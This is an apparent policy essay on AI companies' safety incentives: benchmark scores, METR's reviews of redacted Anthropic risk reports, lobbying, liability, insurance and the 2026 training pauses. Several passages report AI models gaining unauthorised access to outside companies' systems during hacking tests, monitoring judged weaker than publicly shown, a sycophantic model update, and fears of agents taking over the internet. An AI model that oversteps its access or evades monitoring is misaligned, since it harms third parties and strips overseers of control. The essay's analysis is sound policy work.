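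As a made-up example, suppose that across the industry, every 10 points of extra capability come with 8 extra points on a safety test. A company releases a model that is 15 points more capable than its last one and announces that its safety score has risen from 60 to 72. The score would have risen by 12 points anyway, so the company's safety team may have contributed nothing. Now suppose that on another test, the same capability gain normally lowers the score by 12 points. If the model's score stayed at 60, the safety team would have achieved a great deal, but the company would have no improvement to announce. A company that competes on capability can therefore report some safety gains without doing any safety work, and it has little reason to choose tests on which gains would require that work.

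The study undermines the inference that a rising score shows a company has worked on safety. A test that correlates closely with capability can still be useful. If a more capable model repeats fewer falsehoods, its users are better off whatever the cause. The finding also depends on the models in the sample, and companies have since trained theirs in other ways.

A score can also be accurate but come from a test whose conditions differ from those in which the danger arises. Alan Chan, a research fellow at GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that companies' published tests may not have been "representative" of how they actually used the models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that the usual safeguards were not in place when their models broke into other companies' systems during tests. Companies normally run hacking tests this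 way to see what the model can do. But a reader who sees in a system card how well the safeguards work on the public product learns little about a model that runs without them inside the company.

### What METR saw and the public didn't

An outside reviewer who sees the confidential version of a document can show how much the public version leaves out. METR has done this several times for Anthropic. Anthropic's policy lets it redact risk reports to protect trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy, or to comply with the law, but at least 200 employees receive the full text.

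Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed that argument. The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, and their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

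Someone who read only the public report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. Nobody outside the company can say how large the overestimate would be, because Anthropic has kept the examples secret. However, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and it did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes in response to the company's comments but kept all their conclusions.

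Anthropic also stated in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. It was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was a factor of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. The public statement summarized the central estimate fairly but left out this uncertainty, which mattered because a doubling could have put Anthropic's models over its threshold for automated research.

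METR then spent from 12 August to 29 October studying how fast Anthropic was progressing, with access to internal data and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and tell readers where something important was missing. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 times or three times the old one.

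In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1, which is almost no change, to 2.9. The benchmark results alone therefore don't establish how much progress has sped up. METR drew partly on evidence that the public can't see to arrive at "about twice", and to estimate, very roughly, that AI accounted for 80% of the increase by October. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment for both estimates, and Brinsa reports that METR itself thought they had to do so "much more than would be ideal".

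*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too closely connected with Anthropic's staff to count as independent. But METR discloses those social ties, and its criticism of Anthropic's monitoring is hard to explain if it favours the company.

Legislators have learned no more than the public. In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, asked Anthropic about the redactions. The company's head for the UK and Ireland answered on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that Anthropic would not give the committee the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she added, and she called this a trade-off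 that the company continued to assess.

Redaction was a smaller issue in the spring. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot review of the danger that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from cases it points out, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The autumn study was about the speed of research, which is what competitors most want to know about. Companies may therefore be most secretive about the subject that matters most for deciding whether to slow down.

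METR's position has improved in one respect. Anthropic has no veto over METR's published risk analysis under terms it announced in mid-October, as reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

### Lobbying and elections

Governments could require companies to publish more, and companies spend money lobbying them. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, reported more than $26 million.

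Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates), said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its largest backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wants a single, light national framework for AI regulation in place of separate state laws. Meta set up its own super PACs and planned to spend $65 million on state elections in 2026, according to the New York Times. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

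By these figures, the industry's opponents of state regulation had more than nine times as much money as Anthropic gave, though Public First Action has other donors. This suggests that AI companies don't all want the same thing from politicians, and it fits the idea that companies whose business would suffer most from regulation will pay most to prevent it. The money doesn't have to change anyone's mind about AI to be effective. For example, one of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. An affiliated group attacked him over his former employer's work for the immigration authorities.

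Supporting regulation can also serve a company's interests, even when the support is sincere. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, when it already did much of what the law would require. In 2026, a federal bill it had drafted leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the draft stronger in some ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill then before Congress, and weaker in others. He wasn't convinced that the draft was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

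### Reasons for secrecy and reasons to confess

Some secrecy protects the public. If a company published the exact requests that get past its filter for biological weapons, it would help the people the filter is there to stop. Trade secrets are harder to judge because the public's interest and the company's are difficult to separate. If Anthropic is right that its redacted evidence would help other developers, publishing it would add to the danger, and the company would lose its advantage. Gan's finding that publication slows the race doesn't contradict this, because it applies only if every company publishes. But a company could claim this danger to excuse almost any deletion, and only someone who has seen the material can say whether the claim is true. Anthropic's policy is to ask outside reviewers of its risk reports to judge whether its redactions are reasonable.

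Companies also publish much that embarrasses them. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during hacking tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of such tests. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a set it had missed, which contained a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

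Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure. It found the fourth case because it was preparing material for an outsider. When staff know that someone else will read the records, they have a reason to read them carefully first.

The August risk report contained other admissions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, notes that the company had missed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters and had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several more, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. In March, METR compared Anthropic's full report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 with the evidence behind it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented the evidence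 clearly.

These admissions are strong evidence that the companies don't simply hide bad news, but the companies could still be choosing which bad news to release, when, and in how much detail. Most of the examples come from Anthropic, which markets itself partly on its openness. A competitor with a different reputation to protect may publish less, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

### A worried public

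The US public is more worried about AI than one would expect if AI companies controlled what it learns. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026 by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

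The companies and their investors have spent heavily on a more hopeful message, so this is good evidence that they can't control public opinion. But public opinion seems to depend little on what the companies disclose. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* found that 63% already held that view in February. The share hardly changed between the two polls, even though in that time OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems and more than 1,200 employees asked for ways to slow down. The questions and samples differed, so the polls could have missed a small change, but not a large one.

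People can worry about AI without knowing much about it, and their worry doesn't easily turn into political pressure. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, which leaves a worried voter without an obvious way to vote on the subject. Control over details matters most when someone tries to write a rule. A legislator who wants to limit how fast AI improves, unlike a voter, needs to know whether Anthropic's models are improving at 1.3 times their old rate or three times.

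## What makes firms pay for safety themselves

Defenders of the industry argue that AI companies already bear much of the cost of the harm their products do, through lost sales, damages, insurance premiums or fines. This is true for some kinds of harm.

### Customers who want reliable products

A bank that lets an AI agent handle accounts wants it to get the sums right, keep data private and ignore instructions from criminals. If a safer model saves the bank $5 million a year in mistakes, its developer can charge up to $5 million a year more for it. In the simplest economic models, buyers know exactly how risky a product is and subtract the expected harm from what they will pay. A company that can remove $5 of expected harm for $3 will therefore do so, because it can keep some of the $2 difference.

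*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews research on how well this works in practice. Buyers who can't see how safe a product is get less safety than they would pay for. If rival products are close substitutes, companies may compete so hard on safety that they spend more than it is worth. If products differ a lot, each company acts more like a monopolist and spends too little. Safety research also costs the same however many customers benefit, which makes it harder for smaller companies to justify. Suppose a method costs $100 million and is worth $1 to each customer. One company with 150 million customers would pay for it, but none of three companies with 50 million each would.

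Business buyers say that safety matters to them. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 US technology buyers in 2024, and 46% gave security and safety as a reason for switching models, slightly more than gave price (44%) or performance (42%). But in Menlo's 2025 survey, only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier, and Menlo concluded that performance drove their choices. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its surveys deserve some caution. "Security and safety" is also a broad category, and businesses probably take it to mean protecting their own data more than preventing a stranger from building a weapon.

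Customers can also prefer a less safe model. The people who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o liked it, and their approval helped it pass review.

### Profits that depend on a good name

Buyers often learn how good a product is only after paying for it. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained why a seller may keep quality up anyway. Skimping saves money once, but customers who find out stop buying, and the seller loses the profit on all its future sales. If the seller makes a profit of m every year and the interest rate is r, those future profits are worth m/r today. The seller keeps quality up as long as m/r is more than s, the amount it would save by skimping. A seller that only breaks even has no future profits to lose, so customers have to pay somewhat more than the seller's costs to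 give it a reason to keep quality up.

This version assumes that customers always find out. If d is the chance that skimping leads to a failure they notice and blame on the seller, the condition becomes

d × m/r > s.

At an interest rate of 10%, an AI company that makes $1 billion a year in profit has future profits worth $10 billion. If it could save $300 million by skipping some tests, it would still run them if skipping them raised the chance of a failure that drives its customers away by more than 3 percentage points. It would pay for tests that catch everyday errors. But it would skip $300 million of tests that make a disaster only one percentage point less likely, because the expected loss of business from skipping them is only $100 million.

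The company also has to expect its profits to last. If it expected only two more years of them, perhaps because a competitor would then have won the race, they would be worth about $1.7 billion, and the 3% would rise to 17%. Trout reports that reputation also protects buyers less well when there are more firms or their products are more alike.

Share prices provide some evidence of how much reputation is worth. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) found that shareholders of drug and car makers lost much more after a recall than the recall cost. In 1988, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the car recalls and found little sign of this effect. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they faced in legal penalties,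 so almost none of the loss came from damage to their reputation. Customers seem to punish companies that harm them, but not companies that harm outsiders.

In February 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after Google ran an advertisement for its chatbot Bard that contained a false statement about a space telescope. This is the best-known fall in a share price after an AI error, but the error hurt nobody. Investors seem to have worried that Google was falling behind OpenAI, and a company that wants to calm that fear has a reason to release its next model sooner.

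### Chatbots in court

Courts can make a company pay for harm that its customers would overlook. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a company pays if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful.

The difference between negligence and strict liability matters in a race for two reasons. First, courts deciding negligence cases often judge what is reasonable partly by what other companies do, so if every developer tests for a week, a week may look reasonable. Second, negligence cases are usually about how carefully someone acts, which economists distinguish from how much they do. For a driver, these are the care taken on each mile and the number of miles driven. A court might ask whether a developer tested a model properly, but it is unlikely to ask whether the developer should have released two models that year instead of four.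 Strict liability makes the company pay for harm from each extra release even if it tested properly, which gives it a reason to slow down as well as to test.

The lawsuits that have gone furthest concern chatbots and vulnerable users. Megan Garcia sued Character.ai and Google in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.ai chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including the claim that the app was a defective product. Character.ai stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

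The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI had cut months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o to a week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed in November.

Both companies changed their products while facing lawsuits, as the economic argument predicts. They also faced bad publicity and questions from politicians, so nobody can say how much the lawsuits contributed. These cases were unusually easy to bring, because the families had records of what the chatbots had written and knew which company had made each chatbot.

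Outsiders can also win compensation when they can identify the company responsible and the law sets damages for what it did. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of about 500,000 books, or roughly $3,000 a book. The case was about copyright rather than safety, but the victims didn't have to be Anthropic's customers to be compensated.

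Victims of an AI agent that breaks into computers have a much harder time identifying who is responsible. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, which had contacted the FBI by then. Several other public services turned out to have been breached too. If the developer can take nearly a week to notice, a small business with no security staff may never learn whose model was responsible.

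Even a victim who knows may not have a strong case. Experts cited in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) think US law may not cover agents that act against their developers' wishes. The law professor Gabriel Weil also argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that current law falls short.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

A court can't collect money that a company doesn't have. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a company spends x on precautions, an accident causing harm h has probability p(x). The best level of spending for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. But if the company's assets, y, are smaller than h, the most it can lose is y, so it minimises x + p(x)y instead. It stops adding precautions when the last dollar reduces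 its expected liability by a dollar, even though that dollar may reduce the expected harm to other people by five.

If there is also only a chance q that anyone traces the harm to the company and makes it pay, its expected loss from an accident falls to q × y.

Suppose an AI model could cause $100 billion of harm, its developer has assets of $20 billion, and there is a 50% chance that investigators trace the harm to the developer. Extra testing would cost $300 million and reduce the risk by one percentage point. The testing is worth 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, to society, so the company should do it. But it is worth only 1% × 50% × $20 billion, or $100 million, to the company. A company that cared only about profit would refuse, because it would be $200 million worse off.

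The table varies the company's assets and the chance of tracing the harm. The harm, the cost of testing and the reduction in risk stay the same, so testing is always worth $1 billion to society.

| Company's assets | Chance of tracing the harm | What testing saves the company | Does it pay for the $300 million test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 50% | $100 million | No |
| $20 billion | 100% | $200 million | No |
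| $60 billion | 50% | $300 million | Breaks even |
| $100 billion | 50% | $500 million | Yes |
| $100 billion | 100% | $1 billion | Yes |

Even if any harm were always traced to this company, it would not have enough reason to pay for safety, because its assets are too small to cover the harm it could do. With more assets it would, even if it had a 50% chance of escaping blame.

Now suppose that the same company sells a coding agent that deletes customers' files 100 times a year, at a cost of $2 million each time, and that customers can prove what happened in 95% of cases. Testing that costs $50 million would halve the number of accidents. Customers' losses would fall by $100 million and the amount the company owes them would fall by $95 million, so the company chooses to pay for the testing. Its motives are the same as before, but it now bears 95% of the harm instead of 10%.

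The largest AI companies have more to lose than the one in the example, because in a bankruptcy their owners would lose the whole market value of the business, not only its cash and equipment. For the leading developers that value is far above $20 billion, so the judgment-proof problem affects only the very worst disasters. But the critics worry most about those disasters, and a pandemic started with a model's help could cost trillions of dollars.

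Limited assets can also encourage precautions, because precautions use money that victims could otherwise have claimed. Trout credits this point to the economist Randolph Beard. If a company has a 10% chance of going bankrupt through an accident, a dollar spent on prevention costs its owners only 90 cents on average, since they would have lost that dollar anyway in one case out of ten. With a 1% chance, it costs them 99 cents, so the effect hardly matters for rare disasters.

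Evidence from other industries supports Shavell. Small corporations have less for a court to take, and Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) estimated that companies' attempts to escape liability for long-term hazards increased the number of small corporations in the US by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers insure themselves against environmental damage they might otherwise have avoided paying for by going bankrupt. Small producers cut output and did less environmental damage, and much of their production moved to larger firms with better records.

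### What insurance can and can't do

Insurance could solve Shavell's problem by making a company pay for a disaster in advance. If the developer in the example had to carry $100 billion of cover, a fair premium would include the expected payout, which is $100 billion multiplied by the risk of a disaster and by the 50% chance of having to pay for it. Testing that reduced the risk by one percentage point would lower the premium by $500 million. The company would then spend the $300 million on testing, even though it owns only $20 billion.

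Insurance gives a company a reason to pay for safety only if the insurer can verify whether the company did the testing and the law requires the cover. Without that requirement, no company would choose to insure $80 billion of harm that it could never be made to pay for.

Insurance can also make companies more careless, since someone else pays for their accidents. Insurers try to prevent this by leaving part of each loss with the customer, charging riskier customers more, inspecting them and refusing to pay if they broke the policy's terms. Some insurers go further, such as US car insurers, which jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. But Trout also lists failures, where insurers charged too little to win business or helped customers avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

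Trout concludes that insurance would add the most for rare, very large accidents that harm people other than customers, because market forces are weakest there. He expects insurance to do little about these accidents without government action. He prefers a rule that would require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes and encourage one specialised insurer, ideally owned by those developers, to cover them all. Such an insurer could pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone. The rule would also ban each developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in this conclusion, although he says it didn't pay for the research.

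So far, insurers have instead sought to cover less AI risk. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. A month earlier, it had reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. A payout of $300 million would cover 0.3% of the cost of the disaster in the example.

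Insurance exclusions give a company more reason to prevent small and medium-sized accidents, because it has to pay for them itself. But they give it no more reason to prevent accidents that cause more damage than the company is worth, and they leave the victims of those accidents with nobody to collect from.

### Fear of regulators and of disaster

Regulators can impose fines before anyone gets hurt, so fines can cover risks that lawsuits miss. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, set a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026). If that law had required the $300 million test, a company that skipped it would have saved money for the first 300 days, even if it paid the maximum fine every day. A threat to stop the company's sales would give it a much stronger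 reason to run the test.

Companies can respond quickly when regulators make such threats. In January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real women without their consent. Women could be targeted whether or not they were xAI's customers, and some customers evidently liked the feature. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and within days xAI announced restrictions on editing images of real people.

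Companies also have reason to fear the rules that would follow a disaster. Trout compares such a disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged the reputation of the whole nuclear industry. Because competitors would share the harm, each company has only part of the incentive to prevent an accident. If an AI accident led to rules that cost five equal companies $50 billion in total, the company that caused it would bear $10 billion and its competitors would bear the rest.

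Companies have a similar incentive to prevent a disaster that would destroy them too, but the race models already include this shared hazard, and in most of them companies still race.

### Safety that costs something

If these forces work, companies should sometimes accept a worse product in return for less risk. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, did so in October 2026 when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so training was its best chance to limit misuse.

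Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%, so the company gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model is still much better at hacking than the old one. Moonshot also kept its place in the market. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka reported in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro led downloadable models on one independent index. None of the forces described so far obviously explains the decision. Customers who test their own defences would probably have preferred the stronger model, and a foreign hacking victim would find it hard to sue Moonshot. The company may have feared regulators, or its managers may have thought the decision was right.

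Larger developers have made similar choices. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards don't attract ordinary customers, so this is good evidence against the claim that companies do only the safety work that helps sell their products. It is weaker evidence that they do enough, since the cases that became public don't show which sacrifices companies decided not to make.

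### Which harms companies pay for

Trout sorts accidents by who suffers and by how large and frequent they are. Most of the examples below are his, and the last column applies the arguments above.

| Who suffers | Kind of harm | Example | How much the company internalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Small and frequent | A user follows bad advice from a chatbot | Most of it, if users notice the error |
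| Customers | Large and rare | A coding agent adds a bug that shuts down a major platform | Much of it, up to the value of the company |
| Outsiders | Small and frequent | A model reproduces copyrighted work | Little, unless victims can find the company and sue together |
| Outsiders | Large and rare | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes | Very little |

Trout published the last example in 2025, the year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. That break-in did fairly little damage. Porcaro notes that the data the models are known to have taken were answers to a hacking benchmark. OpenAI therefore suffered some embarrassment, but no penalty that reflected how much worse the accident could have been.

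Companies can also avoid paying for harm that is spread thinly across many people. If an AI model makes ten million people each lose $20, the total loss is $200 million, but nobody hires a lawyer over $20. If a group lawsuit has a 5% chance of succeeding, the company expects to pay $10 million, so it would not spend $15 million to prevent the whole loss.

Weil proposed a way to charge companies for disasters they could never pay for, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a company causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. In the earlier example, the company couldn't pay for $80 billion of the harm. If near misses are 100 times as common as the disaster, an extra $800 million for each near miss would make up for that. Under this rule, the break-in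 at Hugging Face could have been very expensive. But a court would have to estimate how much more common near misses are than disasters, and experts disagree enormously about the risk of catastrophe.

### What the SAFE AI Act would change

Legislators have returned to liability after a period of avoiding it. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. The state bills that followed dropped such terms and concentrated on transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). By October 2026, the Trump administration was promoting liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make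 both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with civil and criminal penalties.

The SAFE AI Act goes further than these. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives released a discussion draft on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This provision addresses the bottom row of the table. If an AI agent attacked an outsider's computers, the outsider would have a claim against the agent's developer, whether or not the developer had sold the agent to anyone.

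Suppose the act raised the chance that a developer pays for such an attack from 50% to 90%. For an attack that does $10 billion of harm, testing that reduces the risk by one percentage point would be worth $90 million to the developer instead of $50 million, so the developer would now pay for testing that cost $70 million. For the $100 billion disaster, the developer's saving would rise from $100 million to $180 million, which is still less than the $300 million cost. Liability would therefore make developers pay for many more of the accidents they can afford, but a company with $20 billion still wouldn't take full account of a catastrophe.

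The act has other measures for that. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, require models to meet official standards, and let the commerce secretary block a dangerous release. The sponsors' outline also requires companies to report incidents, which would help victims find out whose model had harmed them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could impose stricter rules.

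A liability rule for unintended actions leaves at least one large gap. If a terrorist persuades a model to help design a weapon, the model is doing what its user intended, so the developer might not have to pay. The official standards would have to deal with that danger.

### Objections to making developers liable

Some people want liability instead of other rules. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, argues that product liability should discipline AI companies and that they shouldn't need government approval for their models (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability suits harms that courts can measure and companies can afford to compensate, but it is a poor answer to a catastrophe, both for the reasons Shavell gave and because lawsuits are slow. Garcia's case took over a year to reach a settlement, and a company that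 expects the AI race to end within two years may not worry much about a verdict that comes later.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Open-source developers give their models away, so they can't add the cost of accidents to the price, and they can't monitor what users do. Strict liability could also affect developers unevenly, because an American court can more easily collect damages from an American developer than from Moonshot. But exempting open-source developers would reward companies for giving up control of their models, and a model that nobody can withdraw may be more dangerous.

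If a developer has to pay for any harm its agent causes at an insurance firm or a law firm, it may prefer to offer the insurance or legal services itself, so that it can supervise the agent. Its customers would then have to compete with the company that supplies their software. The risk of accidents might fall, but a few AI companies would control more of the economy.

Opponents also say that liability would slow innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that an earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, would set back American AI and the economy by letting people sue over AI systems as they do over other products. Trout cites evidence from other industries that liability can encourage or discourage innovation, depending on how heavy it is. Supporters of liability also want slower progress, at least where the danger comes from speed.

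Liability could also make companies more secretive. An engineer who writes down that a filter is failing creates evidence for a future lawsuit, so lawyers may advise her not to. This is a serious problem under negligence, because the victim has to prove that the company knew or should have known about the danger. The problem is smaller under strict liability, because the company pays whether or not it knew, which gives it a strong reason to find the fault first. Trout prefers such no-fault rules partly because they give lawyers less room to argue that a company isn't responsible.

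The European Union will soon provide some evidence, when its strict product liability rules, which now cover software, start to apply on 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim compensation under them for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but businesses can't, so a European company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the legislator Brando Benifei discuss the gaps left when the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

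In the United States, a law's timing may matter as much as its wording. Hashim and colleagues consider delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. In Gan's model, companies that race get through the whole dangerous period in that amount of time.

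## The slowdowns of 2026 as a test

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training because of safety concerns, although no law required it. Companies would be expected to do this occasionally if they suffer much of the harm from unsafe products themselves. But companies driven mainly by competition might also slow down after a bad scare, provided the delay was short and their main rival was slowing too. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing exactly what each company stopped, for how long, and what it lost.

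### From the breach to the second essay

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, during a test. The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July. It had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz), and the programmer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signatories wanted tools for slowing AI development but didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause," according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

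Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running jobs in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each job before letting it resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

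On 31 August, Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in several tests, it stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own hacking tests. For several weeks, it also stopped using its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises). Most of this training had resumed by the time Anthropic announced the pause.

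On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable group of AI agents could do catastrophic damage if it behaved as OpenAI's had. He feared that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside every frontier developer, common limits for companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

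Altman and Musk both backed the call, according to coverage linked in Cheng (2026), *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. They gave up little by backing it at that stage, because the limits on speed needed an agreement that didn't exist. On 29 September, all three men's companies joined Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of controls and audits.

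In November, Amodei published a second essay proposing a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and broader pacing of frontier AI development. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed its next large training run. Amodei presented the company's voluntary actions as first steps towards following the law he wanted.

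### What each pause cost

Anthropic had made several costly changes before July, so the table starts in February.

| Company and time | What stopped | For how long | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Training of Mythos Preview, which went back to an earlier version | Three days of training discarded | No figure |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month | No figure |
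| Anthropic, from early April | Most new product features, as about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | Mostly until early summer | No figure |
| OpenAI, July | Research jobs that let frontier models run code or use internet tools | Varied by job | $4 million to $15 million in computing for the investigation (outside estimate) |
| OpenAI, July to August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | "Great cost and delays", no figure |
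| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | No figure |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Hacking tests of unreleased models | Briefly for its own tests | No figure |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, longer for some | No figure |

The November measures were too recent in early December for anyone to judge their cost.

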